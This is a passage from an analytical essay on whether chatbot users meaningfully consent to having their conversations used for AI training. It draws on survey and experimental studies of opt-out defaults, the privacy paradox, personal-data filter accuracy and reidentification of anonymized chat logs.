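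Their written comments help explain the ratings. One participant could not tell whether the information "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Another wrote, "I don't really know enough about how AI models are trained". For many, the switch was the first sign that a company might train on their conversations, so being offered a way to stop it made them feel less safe. About a third of all participants doubted that privacy controls in general would work as promised.

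Kwesi and colleagues also asked participants to pick the correct definition of each control from a list, and excluded anyone who failed at least two of these checks. The remaining participants could mostly recognise what the switch was for, but some still did not know what it would achieve. They had read only a one-sentence description that left a good deal out, so a fuller one might have worked better. Their favourite control was deletion, which Malki and colleagues' participants more often believed would clear a model's memory, so users seem to feel safest with a control that does less than they think.

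### Agreeing without reading

Many people do not know that they have a choice, and an opt-in scheme could remedy this by asking them. The question would come with an explanation, which people would have a chance to read before agreeing. Two experiments by psychologists and a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis tested what people do with that chance.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found in five studies that people play the ultimatum game differently when they think they are training an AI. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People who thought they were training an AI held out more often for a fair share, even when it cost them money, according to WashU's account of the work, *Humans change their own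 behavior when training AI* (2024). The sums were small, from $1 to $6.

The new experiments in *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) added a consent step. The first experiment varied whether players could choose to let their decisions train an AI, and whether they could read about how it would learn from them. Most players opted in, and most did not read the information. Those who opted in without reading played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it refused more unfair offers. The second experiment compared a brief explanation with a detailed one. Players spent about as long on each, and both affected their choices similarly.

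Some of the difference between readers and non-readers may exist because people careful enough to open an explanation are also quicker to reject a bad offer. Even so, the players who skipped the text behaved as though nobody had mentioned training, so their agreement was not a response to anything in the text.

The high rate of opting in probably does not carry over to chatbots. The players had already agreed to take part in research, and their decisions about a few dollars revealed little that anyone would want to hide. The game also gave players who read the notice a reason to change their behavior, since they could refuse a mean offer in the hope of teaching the AI to be fair. Joan was not trying to teach the AI anything. If a notice had changed her behavior, she would more likely have left out her brother's name, a kind of change the ultimatum game cannot measure.

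The tendency to agree without reading is more likely to carry over, because the study's conditions favoured reading. The researchers asked directly, had the explanation ready, and were asking about a single, fairly narrow use. Someone creating a chatbot account is in more of a hurry, and the text covers far more. Opt-in would therefore not guarantee informed consent, but a person who presses "allow" at least knows that she had a choice, which most of Malki and colleagues' participants had not known.

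Treiman and colleagues focused mainly on the data, which they found to be a mixture of informed and uninformed behavior. Providers' data may be similarly mixed. If more users read and understood the notices, they might type more guardedly, and their conversations might become less useful for training. That would mean that some of the candour in the present data depends on users not having thought about training.

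### Whether a rough idea is enough

Providers can fairly reply that nobody understands everything they agree to. A patient can consent to an anaesthetic without knowing how it works, and a user should not need to know what a model weight is to consent to training. On this view, three quarters of the participants in Malki and colleagues' study knew enough to consent, because they had heard that companies train on chats.

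A person who thinks that ChatGPT searches a database can still make a sensible decision about her privacy. That is harder if she does not know that she can refuse to have her chats used for training, that staff may read what she types, or that the model may retain it. But some mistakes about how the model works lead to mistakes about consequences. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' interviews who thought of their messages as ratings found it hard to imagine how a model could retain and repeat them.

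Faden and Beauchamp's authorization account does not require complete understanding either, but a user cannot authorize training by leaving a switch alone if she does not know that the switch exists. Fewer than three in ten of Malki and colleagues' participants could therefore have authorized training this way, and some of those may have been wrong about what the switch does. The argument that the others authorized training by continuing to use a chatbot after hearing that companies train on chats would be convincing for someone who knew that her own provider trained on her own conversations and accepted this in order to use the chatbot. But having heard of a practice is weaker than knowing that one is subject to it, and a person who thinks she has no say is closer to Faden and Beauchamp's patient who just goes along with the doctor.

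Miller and Wertheimer's fair-transaction account is more generous, because it allows for mistakes that do people little harm. Zhang and colleagues give some support for applying it here. Only three of their 19 participants raised the risk that a model might memorize and reveal what they had typed. When the researchers explained it to the other 16, most were still unconcerned, which suggests that their ignorance had not led them into a choice they would regret. Many said they had shared nothing sensitive, which is a good reason, but a few found the risk too abstract to picture, so they had not really understood the explanation. Four were surprised and more worried than before, and three of them said they might change what they shared, so knowing about the risk earlier would have mattered to them.

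Their reaction is probably a better guide to Joan's case than the majority's, since her letter is plainly sensitive. Unlike the mistake made by Miller and Wertheimer's depression patients, hers could harm her. If Joan believes that deleting the chat will remove the letter completely, she may paste paragraphs she would otherwise have summarised, or type a name she would otherwise have left out.

Under the fair-transaction account, providers must also make an honest effort to explain. Malki and colleagues found that no popular chatbot adequately explained memorization, or what it means for deletion, in its interface, privacy policy or help pages. A provider cannot blame users for not knowing something it has not clearly explained. It also cannot easily claim to be unaware of their confusion, since these surveys are public and one of the survey's five authors works at Google. This strengthens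 the comparison with Jansen's researcher.

### What a better notice could fix

Much of the confusion concerns facts that a provider could state in a few plain sentences. Training is on unless you turn it off. It improves a model that everyone uses, not just your own assistant. People may read some of your chats. If you opt out or delete a chat later, models already trained on it will not change. Malki and colleagues think users should know at least this last fact and how long the company keeps data. Kwesi and colleagues recommend describing each control by its result for the user, with the technical explanation one click away, and showing people which conversations their choice excludes.

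Shortening the notice is unlikely to be enough on its own, since players in Treiman and colleagues' second experiment paid no more attention to a brief notice than to a long one. Showing it when users are about to share private information may work better. Joan signed up a year before she had anything sensitive to share, and the information would have been most useful when she was about to paste the letter. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes a notice of this kind, built into a copy of ChatGPT's interface. When a user tries to send a message that contains certain personal details, a panel opens beside the chat. It marks the details, offers to remove them, make them more general or replace them with fake ones, and links to the training switch.

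Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested the panel on ten computer science students, who are too few and too well informed to represent ordinary users. It is also hard to decide when the panel should interrupt. It looks for names, email and postal addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and social security numbers, so it would have stopped Joan at "Denis Hartley" but not at a BRCA2 variant or a cancer diagnosis. A panel that caught every health question would appear constantly, and people would probably learn to dismiss it as they dismiss sign-up screens. Interruptions can also put off those who most need help. Some of Kwesi and colleagues' participants said that extra login steps would be a burden when they were anxious or depressed, and a privacy warning could be one too.

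Users might find it easier to make choices about a single conversation or topic. Malki and colleagues suggest, for example, letting people rule out training on chats about health. They could then decide once about a category they understand, instead of judging every message. This option would still depend on the provider recognising health conversations, including those that start as requests for recipes.

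Even a well-designed notice cannot tell Joan whether a future model will retain a passage from her letter, what products the company will build on that model, or what methods people will find to extract information from it, because nobody knows these things when she signs up. An honest provider could describe these risks but could not reliably estimate how likely they are.

Whether odds are vague or definite seems to affect what people choose. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had 610 people choose between a standard option and an AI-personalized one, with a threat that their data might leak. The threat changed people's choices when the odds were vague, but not when the researchers stated them. The experiment concerned leaks rather than training, so it is only indirect evidence. But chatbot users also face vague odds, and if vagueness influences their decisions,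 a provider whose notice doesn't mention it is withholding something that matters to them.

People can still consent to uses that are not yet known, since Faden and Beauchamp allow an authorization to be broad. But the notice would have to make clear that Joan is accepting this uncertainty. "Help improve our models" does not do this, because it sounds like a small favour with a known result. A franker notice would say that the company cannot predict every use of its future models, or guarantee that they will retain nothing she types. Some people would still agree, and their consent would be more meaningful. Others might turn the setting off, or keep it on and leave out something like the clinic's letter.

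## What it shows when users leave the setting alone

Joan has never opened the settings page, so her provider's records show an account with training switched on. They would look the same if she had read about the setting and decided to help, and providers treat the two cases alike. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often people keep a default setting because they want it rather than for some other reason. Psychologists and economists have studied this for decades, and privacy researchers have studied the related question of why people who say they care about privacy so rarely act on it.

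### Why people keep a default

Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked 277 members of an online panel whether they would like to hear about more health surveys. Some saw an empty box beside "Notify me about more health surveys", and 48.2 percent ticked it. Others saw an empty box beside "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys". Only 3.7 percent ticked that one, so 96.3 percent counted as having agreed, about twice the rate under the first wording. When the researchers ticked the boxes in advance, about 70 percent agreed under either wording, perhaps because a tick alerted people that there was a decision to make.

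A second experiment, with 235 people, used "Yes" and "No" buttons and sometimes preselected neither. Under the positive wording, 59.9 percent agreed when "No" was preselected, 89.2 percent when "Yes" was, and 88.5 percent when neither was and they had to choose. The opt-out result was therefore much closer than the opt-in result to what people chose without a default. A defender of opt-out could reasonably cite this, but Johnson and colleagues warned against relying on it because people who join survey panels tend to like surveys.

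The effect is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the second experiment with 1,920 Americans and found no default effect, with 61.1 percent agreeing under opt-in and 60.5 percent under opt-out. The wording made a large difference. 91.7 percent agreed under "Notify me" and 28.9 percent under "Do NOT notify me", though some people probably misread the double negative. The same team also repeated a well-known organ donation experiment and found that the default raised agreement from 62.5 to 73.5 percent, compared with 42 to 82 percent in the original study.

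Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues had earlier pooled 58 sets of results, covering almost 74,000 people, in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019). For yes-or-no choices, an opt-out default raised uptake by 27 percentage points on average. Forty-six of the 58 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed none, and in two the default backfired. Because the results vary so much, the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular setting, so it matters why people keep a default.

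*Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the same researchers, gives three reasons why people keep a preset option. They may take it as advice from whoever set it, keeping it is easier than switching, and they dislike giving up something they feel they already have. All three could apply to a training switch. A control labelled "Improve the model for everyone" that is already on looks like a recommendation, and the label makes turning it off sound a little mean. Someone who starts with training off has a protection to lose, but Joan never had that protection because her switch started on.

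The effort of opting out probably matters less than critics suppose, at least for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* directs users through the profile menu, settings and data controls to a single toggle, which takes perhaps fifteen seconds. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks other than memorization, calls chatbot opt-outs deliberately complex and contends that people who cannot afford premium subscriptions must accept training to use the service. The complaint about complexity fits Gemini better, because the same switch also controls saved history. The claim about subscriptions is wrong for ChatGPT, whose free users have the same toggle as paying ones.

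The larger obstacle is that chatbot users may never notice the choice, a possibility most of these experiments leave out. Their participants had the question in front of them and could see both answers. A chatbot user typically sees the question once, as a line on a sign-up screen, if at all. An experiment that finds no default effect among its participants therefore gives little reassurance about people who have never seen the choice.

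### When nobody asks, and when somebody does

Online advertising allows a rough comparison. American advertisers have for years let people opt out of targeted ads through AdChoices, a programme that places a small icon on the ads. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du, in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), found that only 0.23 percent of the ads shown to Americans went to people who had opted out. Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before they track people across other companies' apps and websites, using a prompt with two buttons, neither of them preselected. Estimates of how many people agree vary widely. The analytics firm Flurry estimated about 4 percent of American users in the first weeks, while its rival AppsFlyer later reported more than 40 percent among people who saw the prompt. On either estimate, more than half refused.

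For closely related practices, well under one percent of people refused when they had to find the control themselves, while a majority refused when a prompt asked them. The comparison exaggerates the effect of asking. AdChoices stores an opt-out in a browser cookie, so anyone who clears their cookies drops out of the count. Apple's prompt uses the word "track", which people dislike, and it arrived after years of bad publicity for the advertising industry. But these differences are unlikely to account for the whole gap, and an advertiser who took the 0.23 percent as proof that people were content would have been badly wrong.

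The design of a cookie banner strongly affects how many people consent. Utz, Degeling and colleagues, in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), varied the banner that more than 80,000 visitors saw on a German shopping site. They concluded that if every box started unticked, as European law intends, fewer than one visitor in a thousand would agree to third-party cookies. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), found in a much smaller field experiment that hiding the "reject all" button one click deeper raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. Many of these visitors only wanted to dismiss the banner and pressed whatever did that fastest. Opt-in rates on banners are therefore weak evidence of whether users agree or object.

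Even people who manage websites for a living seldom opt out of AI training. *Who sets the consent signal* (2026) checked 3.4 million sites, mostly in central European national domains, for any signal telling AI companies not to use their content, and found one on 45,837 of them, or 1.3 percent. The rate ranged from 0.70 percent of German sites to 3.82 percent of Czech ones. Some of these signals were not set by the sites' owners. In Slovakia, one vendor had installed the same opt-out file on many of its customers' sites. A default can therefore produce refusals as easily as permissions, and someone counting signals from outside cannot tell whether a site's owner chose either one.

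No large chatbot provider appears to have published its own opt-out rate. OpenAI certainly could. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Download data and methodology*, describe the company's public dataset on how people use ChatGPT, which draws on 1.8 million conversations from July 2024 to December 2025. The sample leaves out users who have opted out of training, so the company knows who they are, but it gives no count. (The dataset also describes only the habits of people who left the switch on, which anyone using it to study privacy should bear in mind.)

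The pop-up Anthropic announced in *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) asked everyone who wanted to keep using Claude whether their chats could be used for training. The share who turned the setting off would therefore be far more informative than the equivalent figure for ChatGPT, even though the switch was already on. Anthropic has not released its figure.

### What can be read from an untouched switch

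Without figures from providers, the best numbers come from a survey of 211 British users by Malki and colleagues. Sixty-one knew that they could opt out of training, and 15 had done it. If the 15 were all among the 61, as they presumably were, then 46 users knew they could opt out but had not, and the other 150 did not know they could.

| Group | People | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know they could opt out | 150 | 71.1% |
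| Knew, and had not opted out | 46 | 21.8% |
| Had opted out | 15 | 7.1% |

Of the 196 people who had left the setting alone, 150 had not known about it, so their inaction is no evidence of what they wanted. Only the other 46, or 23 percent, could have left it on deliberately. A provider looking at these people's accounts would see only 196 unchanged settings and 15 refusals, and might report that 93 percent of its users were content to have their chats used for training. Among the 61 people who knew about the choice, 15, or about a quarter, had refused. Malki and colleagues also write that three-quarters of this group had not opted out, which fits 46 of 61, though they print "41/61".

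That quarter is probably closer to users' real wishes than 7 percent, but it could be too high or too low. People who worry about privacy are more likely to come across a privacy setting, so the 61 may have been warier than the rest, which would make a quarter too high. But some of the 46 may have wanted to refuse and held back. ChatGPT's switch used to turn off chat history as well, and earlier interview studies had found people leaving training on to keep their history. Some may also have doubted that the switch did anything, as one in ten of the survey's participants did.

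The users who knew about the setting were also unusual. People with postgraduate degrees were much more likely to have opted out than those with bachelor's degrees, and so were people who used several chatbots and people who used them for work. With only 15 opt-outs, the sizes of these differences are unreliable. Their direction is plausible, though, and if it holds, training data comes disproportionately from users who know less about their options.

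A larger survey suggests that awareness was even lower than 29 percent. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 weekly chatbot users in the summer of 2024, drawn from a roughly representative sample of British adults. Only 14.1 percent knew that they could opt out of training. If that is right, at most about one in seven users who left the setting alone could have done so by choice. Awareness has probably risen since, with the publicity around Anthropic's change and others, but nobody has published a comparable survey that would show by how much.

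Joan belongs with the 150, who cannot have authorized anything by leaving the switch alone. Some of the 46 may have fully consented by doing nothing, but under an opt-out scheme the provider cannot distinguish them from Joan in its records.

### The privacy paradox

A defender of the default could also argue that even if Joan did not know about the switch, she pasted her clinic's letter into a company's chatbot, which a person who guarded her medical privacy closely would not have done. On this view, her behavior shows her preferences well enough, whatever she might say in a survey.

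People report strong concern about privacy and then do little to protect it, a mismatch researchers call the privacy paradox. In *The Privacy Paradox* (2007), Norberg, Horne and Horne asked students how willing they would be to give a company various personal details. Some weeks later, a market researcher cooperating with the study asked the same students for those details, and they gave considerably more than they had predicted.

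Small rewards widen the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Athey, Catalini and Tucker studied MIT undergraduates who were about to receive $100 each in bitcoin. They asked the students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of them a free pizza in return. The pizza made students much more willing to give genuine addresses, regardless of how much they had said they cared about privacy. Students also tended to choose the bitcoin wallet listed first, even when another suited their stated preferences better. The pizza result is a slightly unfair test of how students valued their own privacy, since the addresses belonged to other people, but the wallet result does not have that problem.

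Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), showed that the value people put on privacy depends on where they start. They gave shoppers at a mall one of two gift cards and let them swap it for the other. One card was worth $10 and anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link it to the shopper's purchases. Of the shoppers who started with the anonymous card, 52 percent kept it, giving up two dollars for privacy. Of those who started with the traceable card, about 10 percent swapped it for the anonymous one. Neither figure is a better measure of how many shoppers would pay two dollars for privacy. A chatbot user whose conversations are used for training by default is in the same position as the shoppers who started with the traceable card.

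Similar gaps appear among chatbot users. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT. Eighty-two percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, ranking them above emails and social media posts but below phone calls and texts. Asked on a 100-point scale whether their conversations would stay private, they answered 40 on average, which leans toward doubt. Yet 47 percent had used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice, 35 percent for personal finances and 27 percent for mental health support.

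The disconnect between concern and behavior may be less stark than Tran and colleagues suggest. People who have asked ChatGPT about a lump or a debt have good reason to rate their conversations as sensitive, so the ratings may partly reflect what people have typed. "Health or wellness advice" covers sleep and stretching as well as BRCA2.

Other surveys suggest that people withhold some kinds of information more than others. Malki and colleagues asked participants what they would share with a chatbot if it were relevant to their task. Ninety-three percent were not at all willing to give their banking details, and 66 percent were not at all willing to give contact details that identified them, but only 21 percent said the same of their health and medical history. Most of Grosse and Ebert's participants likewise reported never typing passwords or passport numbers. In their leisure time, 37 percent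 kept sensitive matters out of the chatbot, while 26 percent used it for such matters and never edited anything out.

The pattern makes sense if people treat a chatbot like a stranger, whom they will tell about their illness but not their address. This approach works less well when they share a letter from a clinic, which contains both.

### Explaining the gap

Economists have tended to explain the paradox as a trade, sometimes called the "privacy calculus", in which people disclose information because the expected gain outweighs the risk. Chatbot users do describe such trades. One of Malki and colleagues' participants wrote that "the user pays the price of privacy" for conveniently presented information, and six had found that removing personal details made the answers worse. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a survey by Liu and colleagues of 846 Chinese adults about health consultations with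 chatbots. Many respondents disclosed personal information despite high concern, partly for convenience and partly because they believed, sometimes mistakenly, that the chatbot would keep it confidential. When that belief is mistaken, a person's disclosure is a poor guide to what risks they would accept.

Another problem with the calculus is that it explains why people share sensitive information, when the question is why they leave the training setting on. Joan got a clear answer about her brother by pasting the letter, but she got nothing for leaving training on, because ChatGPT, like most of its rivals, answers just as well with it off. Leaving it on is a trade only where the provider penalizes refusal, as Google does when it ties Gemini's saved history to the same setting, or where the user wants to help improve the model. Typing sensitive things is evidence that people want the answers,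 but it is hardly evidence that they also want their chats used for training.

Psychologists put more weight on bias. People overvalue an immediate benefit against a vague later harm, follow whatever the screen suggests, and form their preferences on the spot from cues such as which gift card they are holding. The experiments with pizza, wallets and gift cards all support this. Bias also fits the training switch better than the calculus does, because it can explain why people keep the preset option even if they gain nothing from it. But if people's privacy choices mostly reflect how they were asked, a high refusal rate under opt-in is no more authentic than a high acceptance rate under opt-out.

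Some users have a settled preference but are resigned to having no hope of acting on it. One participant in Malki and colleagues' survey wrote that "not using the app doesn't even protect you", and another assumed that the only protection was "safety in numbers". Of the 151 people who gave usable answers to the open questions, 14 expressed this kind of cynicism or distrust, though nobody had asked them about it directly. The doubts in Tran and colleagues' survey also suggest resignation, since people who expect their chats to leak whatever they do have little reason to look for a setting. Malki and colleagues warn that observers can easily mistake resigned inaction for indifference. The records of an opt-out scheme don't distinguish the two, because both groups leave the setting unchanged.

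The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that there is no paradox to explain, because surveys measure how much people value privacy in general, while behavior shows how they judged one risk, with one company, at one moment. That single judgment doesn't reveal how much they value privacy overall. Joan pasted the letter on one evening because she badly wanted an answer, which doesn't mean she doesn't care who reads her medical records. Solove adds that managing privacy separately with every company is an endless task, so it is rational for people to give up on most of it.

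Solove's argument is persuasive against anyone who infers from particular disclosures that people are indifferent to privacy in general. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a person who knows about a service's training switch and leaves it alone is content with training on that service, because the behavior and the claim concern the same thing. As Solove's point about endless tasks suggests, the person may ignore the setting out of fatigue, but a fifteen-second toggle is a small burden for someone who already knows where it is. His argument therefore applies more strongly to Joan than to the 46 people in Malki and colleagues' sample who knew about the switch.

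Some users act on their concern in ways that a count of changed settings would miss. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study of people who used chatbots for their mental health, found that several had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's stated privacy protections. Changing providers is much more trouble than changing a setting, and it protects users only as long as the company keeps its policy, which Anthropic later changed. The study also found that people who knew a lot about how companies handle their data were not reliably more worried or careful, so ignorance can't fully explain why users leave the setting alone either.

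### The users who do not mind

The strongest and most direct evidence for the providers comes from Malki and colleagues, who asked people how concerned they were about ten situations. Training caused the least concern, with 73.9 percent not at all or only slightly concerned that a company might train its models on a user's chats. These were regular users, most of whom had heard of the practice, and they had no obvious motive to play down their feelings. If they are typical, most people who left the switch on would have chosen that setting anyway, and an opt-in scheme would mainly exclude people who do not object.

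Tran and colleagues found some further support for the providers. They showed each participant 30 short scenarios in which someone shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations with another organization, and varied who received the data, for what purpose, and on what terms. Participants rated sharing as less appropriate, by about four points out of 100, when they did not know about it. But there was no statistically detectable difference between their ratings of sharing they had only been told about and sharing they had been asked about in advance, which is roughly the difference between a notice with an opt-out and an opt-in. Whether the purpose was training future AI models or something else made no measurable difference either. Participants also leaned towards letting a chatbot use their chat history in return for more personal answers, but firmly opposed letting it use their email.

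These results don't show that users are enthusiastic. The average scenario scored 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness, and the best terms raised the score by only a few points. The scenarios also involved giving conversations to a third party, which people may dislike more than training by the company they already use.

The low concern about training depends on how the question describes the practice. The table gives the answers to five of Malki and colleagues' situations.

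| Situation | Not or slightly concerned | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains its models on a user's chats | 73.9% | 9.0% |
| The company's staff read a user's chats | 47.8% | 25.2% |
| Information stays in the model after the original has gone | 46.0% | 30.4% |
| A skilled user makes the chatbot reveal other people's chats | 33.7% | 42.1% |
| A company sells insights from health chats to advertisers | 24.2% | 51.7% |

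Several providers have staff read chats as part of training, and a trained model may retain some of what the chats contain. A user who leaves the switch on accepts some chance of both, yet about three times as many people worried about each of them as about training itself. Extraction worried even more people, although that scenario might also bring to mind an ordinary security breach. Some of the 73.9 percent had evidently not connected training with its consequences, as one would expect if they understood "training" to mean improving an app.

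A default can also be judged by how many people's preferences it fails to match. Of the 211 people in the sample, 55 were more than slightly concerned about training, and 15 had opted out. Even if all 15 were among the 55, at least 40 people, or 19 percent of the sample, were concerned but had not opted out. Under an opt-in scheme where nobody changed the setting, the provider would instead be unable to use the conversations of up to 156 people who did not much mind training.

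The opt-out default gets fewer users' preferences wrong, but its mistakes can do more harm. When a provider trains on the conversation of someone who would have refused, that person may lose something she cannot get back, and the people with the most to lose are those who typed things like Joan's letter. Under an opt-in default, a provider that misses a willing user's conversation loses one example among millions, and no provider has shown publicly how much such losses matter.

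A provider could reduce both kinds of mistake by asking everyone a plain question with neither answer preselected. The second experiment by Johnson and colleagues suggests that most willing people will say yes, and responses to Apple's prompt suggest that unwilling people will say no. Some people would still press whatever closed the window. Providers could measure this effect by showing new users the same question with the switch on for some, off for others, and unset for the rest, then comparing the answers. Similar answers across the three groups would be evidence that the default hardly matters, while a wide gap would show how many permissions come from the default alone.

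## How conversations are filtered, reviewed and exposed before training

While Joan's setting is on, her provider may select the conversation about the clinic's letter for training. Software then removes identifying details, and a person may read what is left. Throughout this process, the conversation is also stored on the provider's servers, and it can become public from there without a model revealing it.

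### How filters find personal details

The oldest filters follow fixed rules. A rule for email addresses matches anything shaped like one, and a rule for bank accounts might match a long number only if a word such as "payment" appears nearby. Rules work for details with a standard format, but nobody can write one that covers every name. Many newer filters are therefore small language models, which developers train on labelled examples to tell from context whether "Hartley" is a person or part of an address.

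OpenAI has released a filter of this kind, which de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*. It covers eight categories: names of private people, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates that identify someone, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The model processes the text once and estimates the probability that each word, or part of a word, belongs to each category or is not personal. A further step picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole passage, which makes the filter less likely to delete only half a phone number. The software can then replace each detail with a placeholder. In OpenAI's published example, the filter removes both people's names, the launch date, a file number and the contact details from an email about a product launch.

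Health is not one of the eight categories. De Bourcy and colleagues explain that the filter focuses on identifiers and often leaves in context that is not closely tied to a person, such as Joan's BRCA2 variant.

Microsoft makes a broader promise about its Copilot chatbot. Its help page says that before training, it removes names, phone numbers, addresses, device and account identifiers, "sensitive personal data" and the hidden data in uploaded images, and blurs faces. The same page advises people not to type sensitive information, such as their health status, if they would not want Microsoft to use it for the purposes it describes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for an image generator, is more modest and mentions filtering only to "reduce" personal information in training data.

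### How much filters miss

On a benchmark of invented texts in six languages, Privacy Filter caught 98 percent of the personal details (its recall), and 94 percent of what it flagged was personal. At that recall, a letter with ten identifying details would still have an 18 percent chance of keeping at least one, if each miss were independent of the others.

De Bourcy and colleagues also tested harder cases, using about 1,200 short English examples for each of three conditions. In the first, a clue came before the detail, as in "This is my home landline number", followed by the number. In the second, the clue came after the detail, and in the third there was no clue. The table shows the recall.

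| Type of detail | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Email addresses | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Identifying dates | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Postal addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight categories | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

People who paste a whole letter include the letterhead, where the address appears without an introduction. The filter would probably do better on letters than in the right-hand column, because a letter gives more context than a bare line of text, but it missed most addresses even when a clue came before them.

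Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the same model on 32 datasets. On invented medical consultations, the model caught 82 percent of the personal details, but only 32 percent of what it flagged matched the dataset's labels. The second figure is low partly because that dataset counts only details about the person asking the question. Removing Denis's name from Joan's message, for example, would have been scored as a mistake.

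Uppala also found very low scores for names in Persian and Ukrainian, while OpenAI measured a recall of 86 percent in Arabic and 89 percent in Russian. Many names in Uppala's sentences, which came from encyclopedic and news text, probably belong to public figures whom the filter should leave alone. The same is true of the English sentences, but the filter did about ten times better on those.

Error rates also depend on who labelled the test. Hsu and Berlin (2026), who build filters at Cisco, relabelled two benchmarks for *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*. In one benchmark, the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" was labelled a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. In five categories, including credit card and social security numbers, the new labels dropped between 59 and 86 percent of the combined items. When Hsu and Berlin asked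 two other AI models to judge a sample of these disagreements, the models agreed with the new labels about 70 percent of the time, so those labels are open to dispute as well.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how well its filtering works, because the company uses a version of Privacy Filter that it has trained further, and the published figures do not cover that version. It may perform much better, since a little extra training raised the filter's combined score for recall and precision from 54 to 96 percent on a test of legal and medical questions. Providers also have a reason to avoid the strictest filter settings, which delete more of the ordinary text they want to train on.

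### Identifying someone without a name

Suppose a user types, "I've run the only school on our island since the ferry sank and we lost the old head. In the spring my doctor told me I have bipolar disorder. Do I have to tell the governors?"

Even a perfect filter for names, numbers and addresses would leave the message unchanged. But few islands have a single school, very few of those have lost a head teacher in a ferry accident, and one local newspaper story would give the successor's name. Everybody on the island would already know it. Details that are harmless alone together identify one person, and the reader then learns that person's diagnosis. A careful editor could turn the message into a question from "a head teacher" and keep most of its value for training. To do the same, a filter would need to recognise which combinations of details are rare, and that depends on what else is public.

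In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) measured how hard it is to identify people from redacted transcripts. In December 2025 Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details redacted. Li took the 125 interviews with scientists, found 24 that discussed published work, and had a language model with web search look for the publications. The model found the correct publications for six of the 24 interviews. Some were theses, which have a single author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

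Six out of 125 is under 5 percent, and scientists describing their published research are among the easiest people to identify this way. Still, Anthropic's answer relied entirely on consent, and Li doubts that participants, some of whom had criticised their colleagues, understood how easily someone could identify them.

A provider can also try to identify who wrote an anonymous conversation by comparing it with conversations from known users. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested this on two public collections of real chats in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* They turned each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content, then assigned each anonymous conversation to the user whose earlier chats were most similar. They set the similarity cut-off so that it wrongly matched at most one in ten people who had no earlier chats in the set. They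 correctly matched at least one conversation for up to 10 percent of users in WildChat, a general collection, and for 50 to 75 percent of about 30 programmers using coding agents. The rate was presumably higher for programmers because they keep returning to the same projects. Rewriting the messages to remove identifiers and disguise the style made almost no difference.

Nothing suggests that providers do this with their training data, and it failed for most WildChat users. But while a provider still holds Joan's other chats under her name, keeping the letter separate from her account depends partly on the provider's promise not to restore the link.

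It is easier to infer what kind of person wrote a set of messages. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. After removing messages in which people described themselves, they asked a language model to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The paper is unclear about whether place names remained in the other messages, which would make the country easier to guess. The model also classified half the women as men and guessed the wrong age bracket for everyone over 45. Such guesses do not identify anyone, but even a wrong guess about Joan could affect how someone treats her.

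### The people who read chats

Human reviewers can see personal data that the filters miss. In August 2025, four contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told Business Insider that users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses were often visible. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that the workers found unredacted personal data more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies. Some users talked to the chatbot as they would to a friend or partner and sent it explicit photos. Two of the workers had seen selfies, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies*.

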